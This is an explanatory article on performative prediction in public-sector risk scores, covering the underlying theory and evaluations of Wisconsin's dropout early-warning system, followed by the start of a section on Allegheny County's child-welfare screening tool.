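# When risk predictions change the outcomes they predict in deployed public systems

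## How a risk score can change its own outcome

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person or place is to have a bad outcome. Schools use risk scores to find pupils who may drop out, child-welfare agencies use them to help decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and police forces use them to choose where to patrol. When staff act on a score, they can change the outcome it estimates. This is called performativity, the effect of a deployed prediction on the data that people later use to judge or retrain it.

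Performativity can work in either direction. A self-negating prediction makes its outcome less likely, as when a pupil with a high dropout score gets tutoring and stays in school. A self-fulfilling prediction makes its outcome, or the recording of that outcome, more likely. In both cases, the usual test of comparing a forecast with what happened afterwards is no longer enough to show whether the forecast was right.

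### From training data to retraining

A school district that wants to estimate each pupil's risk of dropping out starts with its records of past pupils, which include their grades, attendance, test results and whether they graduated. The graduation record is the label, the recorded outcome on which developers train and test a model. A label can differ from what happened, as when a pupil who moves away and finishes school elsewhere is recorded as a dropout. The developers fit a model to these records and use it to score each current pupil.

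A risk score can affect a pupil only through what people decide to do with it. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps. A cut-off typically turns the score into a category such as "high risk", and a counsellor or principal then decides what to do about the pupils in that category. What an agency does because of the score, such as tutoring, an investigation or a patrol, is the intervention. Telling a principal that a pupil has an 80% risk helps nobody if the principal would have done the same thing anyway. Years later the district records whether the pupil graduated, and this record becomes a new label. When the developers retrain the model, they fit it to labels that their earlier model helped to produce.

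An agency that wants to send help where need is greatest usually wants a score to estimate the untreated risk, the chance of the outcome if the agency does not intervene. Raji and colleagues write this as E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without the intervention and X is the person's known characteristics. The district sees Y(0) only for pupils it leaves alone, and has to estimate it for the rest. A model fitted to ordinary files instead estimates the risk under whatever mix of help past pupils received. If schools have since got better at helping, the model will overstate today's risk, an error known as "zombie predictions".

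Developers commonly judge a risk score by its calibration and its AUC (area under the curve). A score is calibrated if predicted rates match observed rates, so that about 20% of pupils with a score of 20% drop out. AUC measures ranking. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher score than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Doubling a set of calibrated scores ruins their calibration but doesn't change the AUC, because the ranking stays the same. Giving every pupil the district's average dropout rate produces calibrated scores with an AUC of 0.5, because no pupil is ranked above another.

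A score with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the cut-off that staff use. Raji and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning tool with a reported AUC above 0.80. When outside researchers tested it, the tool missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis and flagged many who did not. A score can have these problems even when its predictions don't affect outcomes.

### Four ways the returning data change

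An agency's use of a risk score changes the data it later collects, for four reasons. The intervention can change the real outcome, closer scrutiny can change what staff record, and the decision can determine whose outcomes anyone sees. People can also change their behaviour because the agency scores them. Several of these may happen at once, but they distort the records differently.

Help given in response to a risk score can change the outcome the score predicted. Suppose a district gives each of 1,000 pupils a 40% risk of dropping out, and 40% of them would drop out without help. The scores are correct about the pupils' untreated risk. The district then helps all of them, which halves their risk, so 200 drop out instead of 400. Anyone who now checks calibration will find that pupils with a score of 40% dropped out at a rate of 20%, and may conclude that the scores were twice as high as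 they should have been. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes this difficulty with school early-warning systems, where more effective help makes correct predictions look less accurate.

The 200 dropouts fit other explanations equally well. The pupils' risk without tutoring might have been 20%, with tutoring having no effect, or 10%, with tutoring doubling it. The dropout count alone cannot establish whether the score was accurate or the tutoring helped, so a district that credits its tutoring may be as mistaken as one that discards its score.

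Helping flagged pupils can also make the flag appear worse at ranking pupils by risk. Suppose there are also 1,000 unflagged pupils, 20% of whom drop out. Without help for the flagged pupils, the flag alone would have had an AUC of about 0.62. With help, 20% of each group drops out and the AUC falls to 0.5, the same as guessing, even though the flag correctly identified the pupils who were at higher risk without help.

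This misreading can harm pupils when developers retrain the model. A new model fitted to these records will give similar pupils a score of 20%. If the district offers help only above 30%, those pupils lose it and their dropout rate returns to 40%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) lists such underestimation among the main risks of successful intervention. The paper also describes the opposite danger, in scores that predict death in hospital. A high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. If the patient then dies, the death counts as evidence that the score was right, and a model retrained on such deaths will overstate the risk of similar patients.

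**Scrutiny changes the record.** Suppose an agency scores two groups of 1,000 people, flags one group, and watches it more closely. The true rate of the outcome is 10% in both groups, so the score carries no information about the outcome.

| | Flagged group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Share the agency detects | 60% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 60 | 30 |
| Recorded rate | 6% | 3% |

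In the records, the flagged group is twice as risky as the other group. The flag has an AUC of about 0.59 against the recorded labels but 0.5 against the true outcomes. A model retrained to predict 6% for the flagged group and 3% for the other would be perfectly calibrated to the records, but it would understate the true rate in both groups and keep sending staff to the group they already watch. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, 2023) describes a similar loop in policing, where officers repeatedly return to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate.

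Sociologists would hesitate to call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reserves the term for cases in which the belief makes the outcome come true, and excludes those in which an observer only perceives that it has. Public bodies need the same distinction because patrols can raise the recorded rate either by provoking offences or by noticing more of them, and these problems call for different remedies. A change in the true rate can also cancel out a change in detection. If the agency's attention halved the true rate in the flagged group to 5%, and staff still detected 60% of cases, they would record 30 cases there, as many as in the other group, so the comparison would not show the reduction in harm.

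**The decision determines which outcomes can be observed.** A court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial if released. Outcomes that exist only for cases in which a particular decision was taken are called selective labels. Detained defendants have no label, whereas in the dropout example the district has a label for every pupil but the help has altered it. If judges follow the score, they release few high-scoring defendants, so the upper end of the scale, where the agency most needs data, goes untested. The high-scoring defendants whom judges do release are a poor substitute for those they detain, because the judge may have seen something reassuring that is not in the data.

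**People respond to the scoring.** This is called strategic classification. A borrower may change payment habits to win a loan. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who exaggerates symptoms because "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. The books enter the data without the reading habits that used to go with them, so the correlation between books and success weakens. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models behaviour as a response to the stakes of a classification. The effect is probably weaker where people do not know that a score exists, or see only its result. Much of the theory assumes that people react to a model's exact parameters,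 which Kehrenberg and colleagues concede is seldom realistic.

### From Merton to a mathematical theory

The idea is much older than machine learning. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a fictional solvent bank that fails because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. The prophecy is false at first but prompts behaviour that makes it true. Merton saw that this corrupts the evidence as well as the outcome, because the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along. He called the result a "reign of error". His main concern was race. White trade unionists excluded Black workers from their unions, saying they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of those workers with little other than strikebreaking to live on. In a footnote he mentions the reverse case, the "suicidal prophecy", which corresponds to a self-negating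 prediction.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can account for its own influence. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), sets out the argument. R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction ŷ. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump, at least one prediction satisfies R(ŷ) = ŷ and so comes true after publication.

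Cut-offs break this condition. In the dropout example, a score of 40% brings help and leads to a rate of 20%, while a score of 20% brings no help and leads to a rate of 40%. With the cut-off at 30%, no single score that the district could give these pupils matches the resulting dropout rate. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that if predictions are partly random, developers can always find a predictor that is calibrated, in a suitably defined sense, even where outcomes change abruptly with the score.

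### Stable models and optimal models

The modern theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. The paper replaces the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that arises once an agency deploys that model. A loss function ℓ measures the error on each case Z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

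PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if it has the smallest expected loss of any model on the data that its deployment produces. Developers who retrain it on those data get the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. Each person has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the model predicts the outcome with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's real influence and ε is how strongly the prediction pulls the outcome towards itself. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Setting μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25 gives the following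 results for people with X = +1.

| Model | θ | Predicted rate | Rate after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before any deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model is calibrated, while the optimal model overstates the rate by ten points. The optimal model still has the smaller loss because its exaggerated predictions push people's probabilities further from 50%, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the world as it is, from steering, which means changing the world so that the model fits it better. If the outcome is a crime or a dropout, this kind of steering improves accuracy by making high-risk people worse off. In this theory, the "optimal" model is the one that minimizes the chosen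 loss. Kim and Perdomo point out that an agency could choose a loss that counts bad outcomes and ignores accuracy, which would make a different model optimal.

Agencies can check stability fairly easily by collecting data under the current model, fitting a new one, and seeing whether it does any better. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model only under certain conditions. Showing that a model is optimal is much harder, because agencies generally can't learn much from data gathered under one model about what would happen under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

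Calibration after deployment is therefore weak evidence of a good score. Perdomo proved that a predictor can be stable and pass every calibration test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an agency's treatment of people depends on their score, so that those scored 50% have the outcome half the time and those scored 0% never have it. Scoring everyone 50% would be calibrated but wouldn't help the agency identify who is at risk, while scoring everyone 0% would be both calibrated and always correct. An agency that had only ever used the 50% score couldn't learn this from its own data.

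### When the prediction changes only the outcome

The theory is very general and hard to apply because it lets the whole distribution depend on the model. Kim and Perdomo narrowed it to outcome performativity, the special case in which a prediction changes a person's outcome but not their recorded characteristics. For example, a dropout score may affect whether a pupil graduates, but it cannot alter last year's grades. The chance of the outcome is then a function p\*(x, ŷ) of the person's characteristics x and the prediction ŷ. For the 1,000 flagged pupils, p\* is 20% with the flag and 40% without it.

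This simplification leaves out strategic behaviour, which changes x. It also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that limited budgets break this assumption, since a tutor who takes on one pupil may have to drop another. The formula also doesn't distinguish a change in how often an event happens from a change in how often it is recorded. In the scrutiny example, the chance of a recorded case is 6% with the flag and 3% without it, and the formula would be the same if the flag had doubled the true rate.

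Learning p\* requires comparing similar people who received different predictions, but a single deployed model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same characteristics. A difference between flagged and unflagged pupils may therefore come from the flag or from whatever led the model to flag them. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. For the simplest case, in which the effect is the same for everyone, it derives a formula for the number of people each group needs and checks it in simulations. By this formula, detecting a fall in the outcome rate from 40% to 20% takes about 41 pupils per group, while detecting a fall from 20% to 18% takes nearly 3,000. At these sizes the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so a real trial would need more pupils. In a school or a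 child-welfare office, random predictions would also withhold help from some people who need it and send investigators to some families without cause.

### How the recent surveys organise the field

Kehrenberg and colleagues organize the research by how the world responds to a model, which they call the distribution map, and by how much developers know about that response. They then sort the algorithms by whether they seek a stable or an optimal model. Developers may have a simulation or an explicit mathematical model of the response, or they may have only the results of real deployments, which are slow and expensive to obtain. Fybish and Susnjak review 84 works, moving from mechanisms to risks to remedies, and cover monitoring and system design as well as algorithms. They also offer practitioners a grid that rates a use of prediction as low, medium or high for both the strength of its influence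 on the data and the seriousness of the consequences.

This literature has little field evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no data set that records how the real world responded to a range of models, and most experiments add an invented response to a fixed set of real data. Outcome performativity is easier to study in practice because people's characteristics don't change, and the survey cites a few studies of it with real data, although they were mainly about other questions.

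## Wisconsin's dropout score: did a high-risk label help pupils graduate?

In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which for about ten years scored middle-school pupils on how likely they were to finish high school on time. By 2021 four cohorts of scored pupils had reached graduation age, so researchers could check whether the scores were accurate and whether acting on them had helped. Around 90% of Wisconsin pupils graduate on time, one of the highest rates in the United States, but the gaps between groups are among the largest. In 2019–20 more than 94% of White pupils graduated on time, against 75% of Black pupils.

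The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a summary of the technology news organisation's reporting, traces the system to a budget dispute. In 2011 the department requested $20 million in grants for struggling districts, but Scott Walker, then the governor, cut the grants along with other school funding. The department turned to prediction instead, hoping that schools could find likely dropouts as early as sixth grade and help them in time.

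Most of what researchers know about DEWS's results comes from *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated the system using nearly a decade of the department's data and models.

### How pupils received a risk label

DEWS used more than 40 pieces of information about each pupil, including state test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, sex, disability and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, which indicates a low family income. Some described the pupil's year group, such as its size and average test scores. A set of machine-learning models used this information to estimate the pupil's probability of graduating within four years of starting high school, so a low score meant a high risk. Not graduating on time included graduating a year late as well as dropping out.

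Each year, the department trained a new model for each grade, using the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14 years old, learned from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. DEWS had scored three of those five year groups, so the training data already reflected any help the scores brought them. The published results concern pupils who were in eighth grade between 2013–14 and 2016–17. On the same schedule, their models would have learned only from pupils who were in eighth grade before the first available scores. Retraining on outcomes already changed by such help is therefore unlikely to explain the published results.

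Each score came with a margin of error, about three percentage points for nearly every pupil. A pupil got a high-risk label if the score plus the margin was below 78.5%, a low-risk label if the score minus the margin was above 78.5%, and a moderate-risk label otherwise. The table gives the approximate score range for each label and the graduation rates that Perdomo and colleagues found among about 215,000 pupils.

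| Risk label | Estimated chance of graduating on time | Share of pupils in a typical year | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Below about 75.5% | 11% | Just under 70% |
| Moderate | About 75.5% to 81.5% | 6% | 83% |
| Low | Above about 81.5% | 83% | Nearly 97% |

Schools could choose whether to look at the results, which the department published on a website for school staff. High-school counsellors mainly used them to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but didn't require it. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, though one login a year is weak evidence of regular use. Larger districts and those with lower graduation rates logged in more often. When The Markup surveyed more than 400 districts, 80 replied, and 38% of those said they used the predictions.

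The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction wanted its warnings to help prevent pupils from dropping out. It told PBS Wisconsin, for *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), that the purpose of predicting the future was to "change course in the present". In the department's example, a school responds to a pupil's high-risk label and poor attendance with a programme to improve attendance. If the pupil graduates because of the programme, the high-risk label is a self-negating prediction.

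Schools did not always respond with help of that kind. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. The same label could therefore lead to quite different treatment in different places, and any estimate of its effect is an average over all these treatments.

### Good ranking, inaccurate percentages

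The gaps between the three groups in the table show that DEWS ranked pupils reasonably well. Its AUC was 0.80, down from 0.86 in the early work on the system. One would expect this fall if schools had helped the pupils at highest risk, but also if the models had become outdated.

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. This is close to the share of high-risk pupils who graduated in the larger study. The figure sounds worse than it is, because a pupil with a 70% chance of graduating gets a high-risk label, and if that estimate is exactly right, seven in ten such pupils will graduate. Todd Feathers, the reporter who led the investigation, told PBS Wisconsin that the department had accepted more false alarms to catch more of the pupils who would drop out. Any pupil who graduated because of the label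 would also count as a false alarm.

The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time. Among the pupils whom Perdomo and colleagues studied, about 80% of non-White pupils with scores of around 60 graduated, as did about 80% of White pupils with scores of only around 35.

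This difference matters when help is scarce. If a White pupil and a non-White pupil had the same real chance of graduating, the White pupil would have a lower score, so a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White pupil first. The researchers found the same problem for pupils with disabilities and pupils from poorer families, whose scores were also closer to the truth than their peers' scores. They could not tell whether this had widened the gaps in graduation.

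There are at least three explanations for why pupils did better than their scores implied:

- Schools may have helped pupils because of the scores, so that some who would have dropped out graduated instead.
- Graduation may have become more common for other reasons. The models learned from pupils at least five years older, and two of the four year groups in the study graduated during the COVID-19 pandemic.
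- The models may have been badly calibrated from the start, even for the pupils whose records the department used to build them.

All three would leave the same pattern in the records, and more than one may be true.

### Comparing pupils on either side of the cut-off

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to separate the effect of the label from the risk that led to it. This method compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A pupil whose score plus margin comes to 78.4% is labelled high-risk, while one at 78.6% is labelled moderate-risk. They are otherwise almost identical, so which label they get is close to chance.

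The researchers compared only pupils whose score plus margin (u in the formula below) was within one percentage point of the cut-off and whose districts logged in to the website at least once a year. This left 1,888 of about 215,000 pupils.

Next they fitted a straight line to graduation on each side of the cut-off, which allows for the fact that pupils with higher scores graduate more often anyway:

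Y = α + τH + γ(u − 0.785) + βH(u − 0.785) + error

Y is 1 if the pupil graduated on time and 0 otherwise, and H is 1 if the pupil had a high-risk label. The line above the cut-off has slope γ, and the line below it has slope γ + β. The effect of the label is τ, the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. If the label had no effect, the lines should meet there.

The method fails if something besides the label changes abruptly at the cut-off, or if schools can push particular pupils across it. The researchers found no unusual bunching of pupils on either side of the cut-off, and pupils just above and below it had similar attendance, family income and racial background.

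The gap was 4.8 percentage points in favour of pupils labelled high-risk, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The researchers repeated the comparison with narrower and wider bands around the cut-off and for particular groups of pupils. They did the same for the boundary between low and moderate risk.

| Comparison | Pupils | Estimated effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
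| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Same, band half as wide | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Same, band twice as wide | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Same, girls only | 782 | −0.1 | −10.0 to 10.0 |
| Same, non-White pupils only | 1,086 | +1.8 | −7.0 to 10.7 |
| Same, pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunch | 1,476 | +2.8 | −5.0 to 10.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

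Most of the estimates are positive, but every interval includes zero. Perdomo and colleagues also report a 75% interval for the main result, from 0.8 to 8.7, which excludes zero but is a much weaker standard of evidence. Doubling the width of the band halves the estimate but doesn't change the conclusion, so their description of the findings as insensitive to the band's width is true only of the conclusion.

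An effect of five percentage points would be valuable. It is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. If it held for every high-risk pupil, not only those near the cut-off, about 340 more pupils in each year group of 65,000 would graduate on time. That would raise the state's graduation rate by only half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes.

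The study was too small to reliably detect an effect of 4.8 points. The main interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or nearly 10 points. Among moderate-risk pupils 17% failed to graduate on time, so an effect that large would mean the label prevented more than half of those failures. A study like this would miss a true effect of 4.8 points about seven times in ten. Detecting it reliably would take roughly four times as many pupils near the cut-off.

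News reports made the result sound more certain than it was. The published estimates are compatible with no impact, a large benefit or a small harm. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had had no effect on whether high-risk pupils graduated. When the interviewer on PBS Wisconsin asked whether help from schools might explain the wrong predictions, Feathers replied that the researchers had tested for this and found no impact.

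Even a precise estimate would apply only to pupils near the cut-off, and most high-risk pupils had lower scores. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, schools could also set their own threshold. A counsellor who worked from the scores would have treated pupils just above and just below 78.5% alike. In either case, DEWS could have helped many pupils without producing any gap at the state's cut-off.

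Another problem is that the login records begin in 2018, but the pupils in the study entered ninth grade between 2014 and 2017, when counsellors would have made most use of their labels. Some districts that the researchers counted as users may not have been using DEWS at the time, which would pull the estimate towards zero.

The results cast doubt on help as the main reason the scores were too low. White pupils with scores of around 35% graduated at a rate about 45 percentage points higher than predicted, while even the top of the main interval for the label's effect is under 12 points. Pupils with such low scores may have received far more help than those near the cut-off, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but drift or a poor model probably accounts for much of the gap.

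### Using the predictions to predict the outcome

Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test, adapted from Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), to look for effects away from the cut-off. If a prediction changes a pupil's outcome, knowing the prediction should help to forecast the outcome, even for someone who already knows all the data used to make the prediction.

The researchers trained two new models on 80% of the pupils and tested them on the remaining 20%. One model used only the pupil information that DEWS used, and the other also used each pupil's DEWS score and risk label. The researchers detected no improvement from adding the score and label. The AUC was 0.863 with them and 0.862 without them, and the average errors were practically the same.

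This would be strong evidence if DEWS had assigned its predictions partly at random. But suppose it gives a high-risk label to every pupil who misses more than 20 days of school, and the label always brings effective help. A new model trained on attendance data can already account for the higher graduation rate just past 20 missed days. Adding the label would not improve the model's predictions, because attendance fully determines the label. The test would show no difference even though the label had a large effect.

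The department retrained the DEWS models every year, so similar pupils could get slightly different scores in different years. This provided a little of the variation that the test needs. The researchers treated these differences as if they were random, but acknowledged that the differences might be too small or not random enough. The result is consistent with the label having no effect, but is weak evidence for that.

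The new models' results suggest that the AUC of DEWS fell because the deployed models were out of date or poorly fitted. Using the same kinds of information as DEWS, the new models ranked pupils in the same year groups about as well as the early work had suggested was possible. If help had erased much of the difference between high-risk and low-risk pupils, the new models should have ranked them poorly too. However, the new models had an advantage, because they could be trained on data from classmates of the pupils used to test them.

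### Randomized trials of early warning systems

A randomized trial avoids many of these difficulties by giving the system to some schools and not others. Perdomo and colleagues summarize two such trials. In the first, reported by Faria and colleagues in 2017, the US Department of Education recruited 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. About half of the schools, chosen at random, introduced an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent in those schools than in the others, but there was no detectable effect on the other outcomes, including suspensions and low grades. The schools had considerable trouble putting the system into practice.

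Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) ran a similar trial in 41 schools over two years and reached similar conclusions. Neither trial covered all four years of high school, so they can't show whether early warnings raise graduation rates. They do show that schools can adopt a warning system and see little change in the problems it is meant to help fix.

These trials also differed from the Wisconsin study in that they compared schools with and without a whole system, including any training and meetings that came with it, while Wisconsin's regression discontinuity compared two labels within a system that every school could already use. A system could lead a school to pay more attention to all its pupils even if the high-risk label made no difference. The label could also direct help to some pupils at the expense of others, leaving the school's average unchanged.

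Wisconsin schools received little support in using the scores. In *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, Clune and Knowles (2016) considered how to connect DEWS to a structured process for choosing and monitoring help for pupils. The department offered training and online guides, but Sara Croney, a district superintendent, told The Markup that officials "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Perdomo and colleagues suggest that a lack of guidance and resources may explain why they found no clear effect.

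### Scoring schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data they had about each pupil, and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local income. They then used each model to pick the 11% with the highest predicted risk from about 40,000 pupils who were not in the training data.

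The pupils picked by the individual model had an on-time graduation rate of 61%, compared with 68% for those picked by the school-level model. The individual model was better at finding pupils who would not graduate on time, but the researchers argue that the difference hardly matters for targeting help. Suppose a programme raises any pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points unless that chance is already close to 100%. It would produce about 220 more graduates in either group, because both have plenty of room to improve.

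The argument depends on the programme having the same effect on everyone. If it instead prevented one in ten failures to graduate, it would add about 170 graduates in the first group and 140 in the second, and the individual model would be worth having. But the pupils whom the school-level model picked may have been easier to help, because they had better attendance and test scores. The Wisconsin data can't show which assumption is right, because nobody has field-tested either way of targeting help.

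The school-level model works as well as it does because Wisconsin's districts are segregated by income and race. Five schools out of more than 500 account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within most schools, pupils have similar estimated chances of graduating. The researchers warn against applying their results to places with a different make-up, such as New York City.

Its main drawback is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful districts. About 10% of the pupils in the test were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the individual model put their chance of graduating below 90%. Perdomo and colleagues argue that these pupils attend schools with more resources and fewer pupils at risk, so staff have more time for them. That seems plausible, but the study did not measure it.

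Scoring schools would also widen the choice of interventions, since a state can give smaller classes or better buildings to a school but not to one pupil. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) quotes Perdomo calling this approach a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation. It would also avoid labeling individual children.

### What a label may do to a pupil

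A high-risk label could harm pupils if teachers came to expect less of them. The Markup raised this possibility, particularly for Black and Hispanic pupils, but did not measure it. None of the pupils Feathers interviewed had known that DEWS existed, so the label could not have discouraged them directly. Any harm to them would have had to come through the way staff treated them.

Several pupils who learned of the label found the idea demeaning. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black pupils at a high school near Milwaukee, objected to the state's use of race and wrote that the state should improve schools and help pupils directly. Feathers pointed out that ninth-grade staff may see a pupil's label before meeting the pupil. If such labels lowered teachers' expectations, the regression discontinuity could only have measured this effect combined with any benefit from extra help. An overall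 effect near zero could mean that the label did nothing, or that it helped some pupils and harmed others.

The Markup also found that DEWS raised false alarms more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. This is consistent with the finding that White pupils would come first for help. More Black and Hispanic pupils have scores below the cut-off, so more of those who go on to graduate will have had a high-risk label. But at any given score, non-White pupils were less likely to graduate than White pupils.

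The department rejected the charge of racism. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was "math that reflects our systems" and that the education system itself was systemically racist. She also said the reporters had fundamentally misunderstood how DEWS worked, but did not explain what they had misunderstood. In a fuller reply to PBS Wisconsin, the department agreed that the effect of such words on pupils was a concern and said the label was meant to give pupils access to help.

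That defence depends on the help working. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the campaign group Center for Democracy & Technology, told García Mathewson that US civil-rights law allows a government to use race only for a compelling purpose and in a narrowly tailored way. Preventing dropout is probably a compelling purpose, but using race to do it is hard to justify without good evidence that the labels prevent dropout.

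### The withdrawal of the scores

In September 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told García Mathewson that it was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. Weeks later, it told district administrators in a letter that it was pausing DEWS and a related system that predicted college readiness. It took both systems' data off its website for schools on October 12. Its stated reason for the pause was that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and pupils. The letter did not mention accuracy, race or the evaluation.

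The pause was still in place in August 2026, when the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction was telling schools that the data were unavailable and that it was evaluating the future of the systems. It advised schools to use local data to decide which pupils to help.

Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate has continued to improve, reaching 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. This can't show whether schools are better off without DEWS, because most pupils in that year group were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the department was still issuing scores. Pupils who started sixth grade as the scores disappeared will not finish high school until 2030. Even then, they will have no obvious comparison group, because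 the department withdrew the scores from every district at once.

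## Allegheny County's child-welfare score: predicting the agency's own decisions

Wisconsin could compare its dropout scores with graduation records, but child-welfare agencies have no comparable record of maltreatment, because much of it happens at home and is never discovered. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to score reports of possible maltreatment. The tool predicts whether a court will remove a child from home. Removal normally follows an investigation, and the score helps staff decide which families to investigate.

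### From a phone call to a score

The county calls each report a referral. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse. Most other referrals allege neglect, and call screeners and their supervisors decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", those families. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county received 15,768 referrals in 2017, and about three-quarters were ones that staff may screen out. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that such calls sometimes stem from poverty rather than abuse.

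Before 2016, screeners could already look up a family's records, but they had little time to read them and little guidance on how to weigh them. When the developers applied their model to past referrals, they found that staff had screened out a quarter of the children it placed at highest risk. Staff had also screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those led to removal within two years.

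The tool gathers county records on everyone named in a referral, including past child-welfare cases, jail stays and juvenile probation. It does not use race. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20, with 20 going to the 5% of children with the highest predicted risk. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

The county has changed the tool several times. The table draws on *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' report on the second version, and on *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

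| Version | In use | Label | Default rules for neglect referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal within two years if screened in; another referral within two years if screened out | Screen in the highest removal scores |
| 2 | From November 2018 | Removal within two years if screened in | Screen in if the top score is above 17 and any child is 16 or under; screen out if it is below 11 and every child is at least 12 |
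| 3 | From July 2019 | Same as version 2 | Same high-risk rule; from October 2019, screen out if the top score is 12 or below and every child is at least 7 |

Staff can override every default, but a supervisor must approve a decision to screen out a high-risk referral. Since version 2, the tool has displayed the name of the rule instead of a score when a default applies. The developers expected the high-risk rule to cover 24% of referrals and the low-risk rule 4%. Only about 15% of children score above 17, but one such child puts the whole household under the high-risk rule, so larger families are more likely to meet it.

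Version 2 has an AUC of 0.76, compared with about 0.70 for version 1. The developers first reported 0.77 to 0.78 for version 1, but some siblings were split between the training and test data, which inflated the result. These figures measure how well the tool ranks investigated children by their chance of removal, not by the danger they face.

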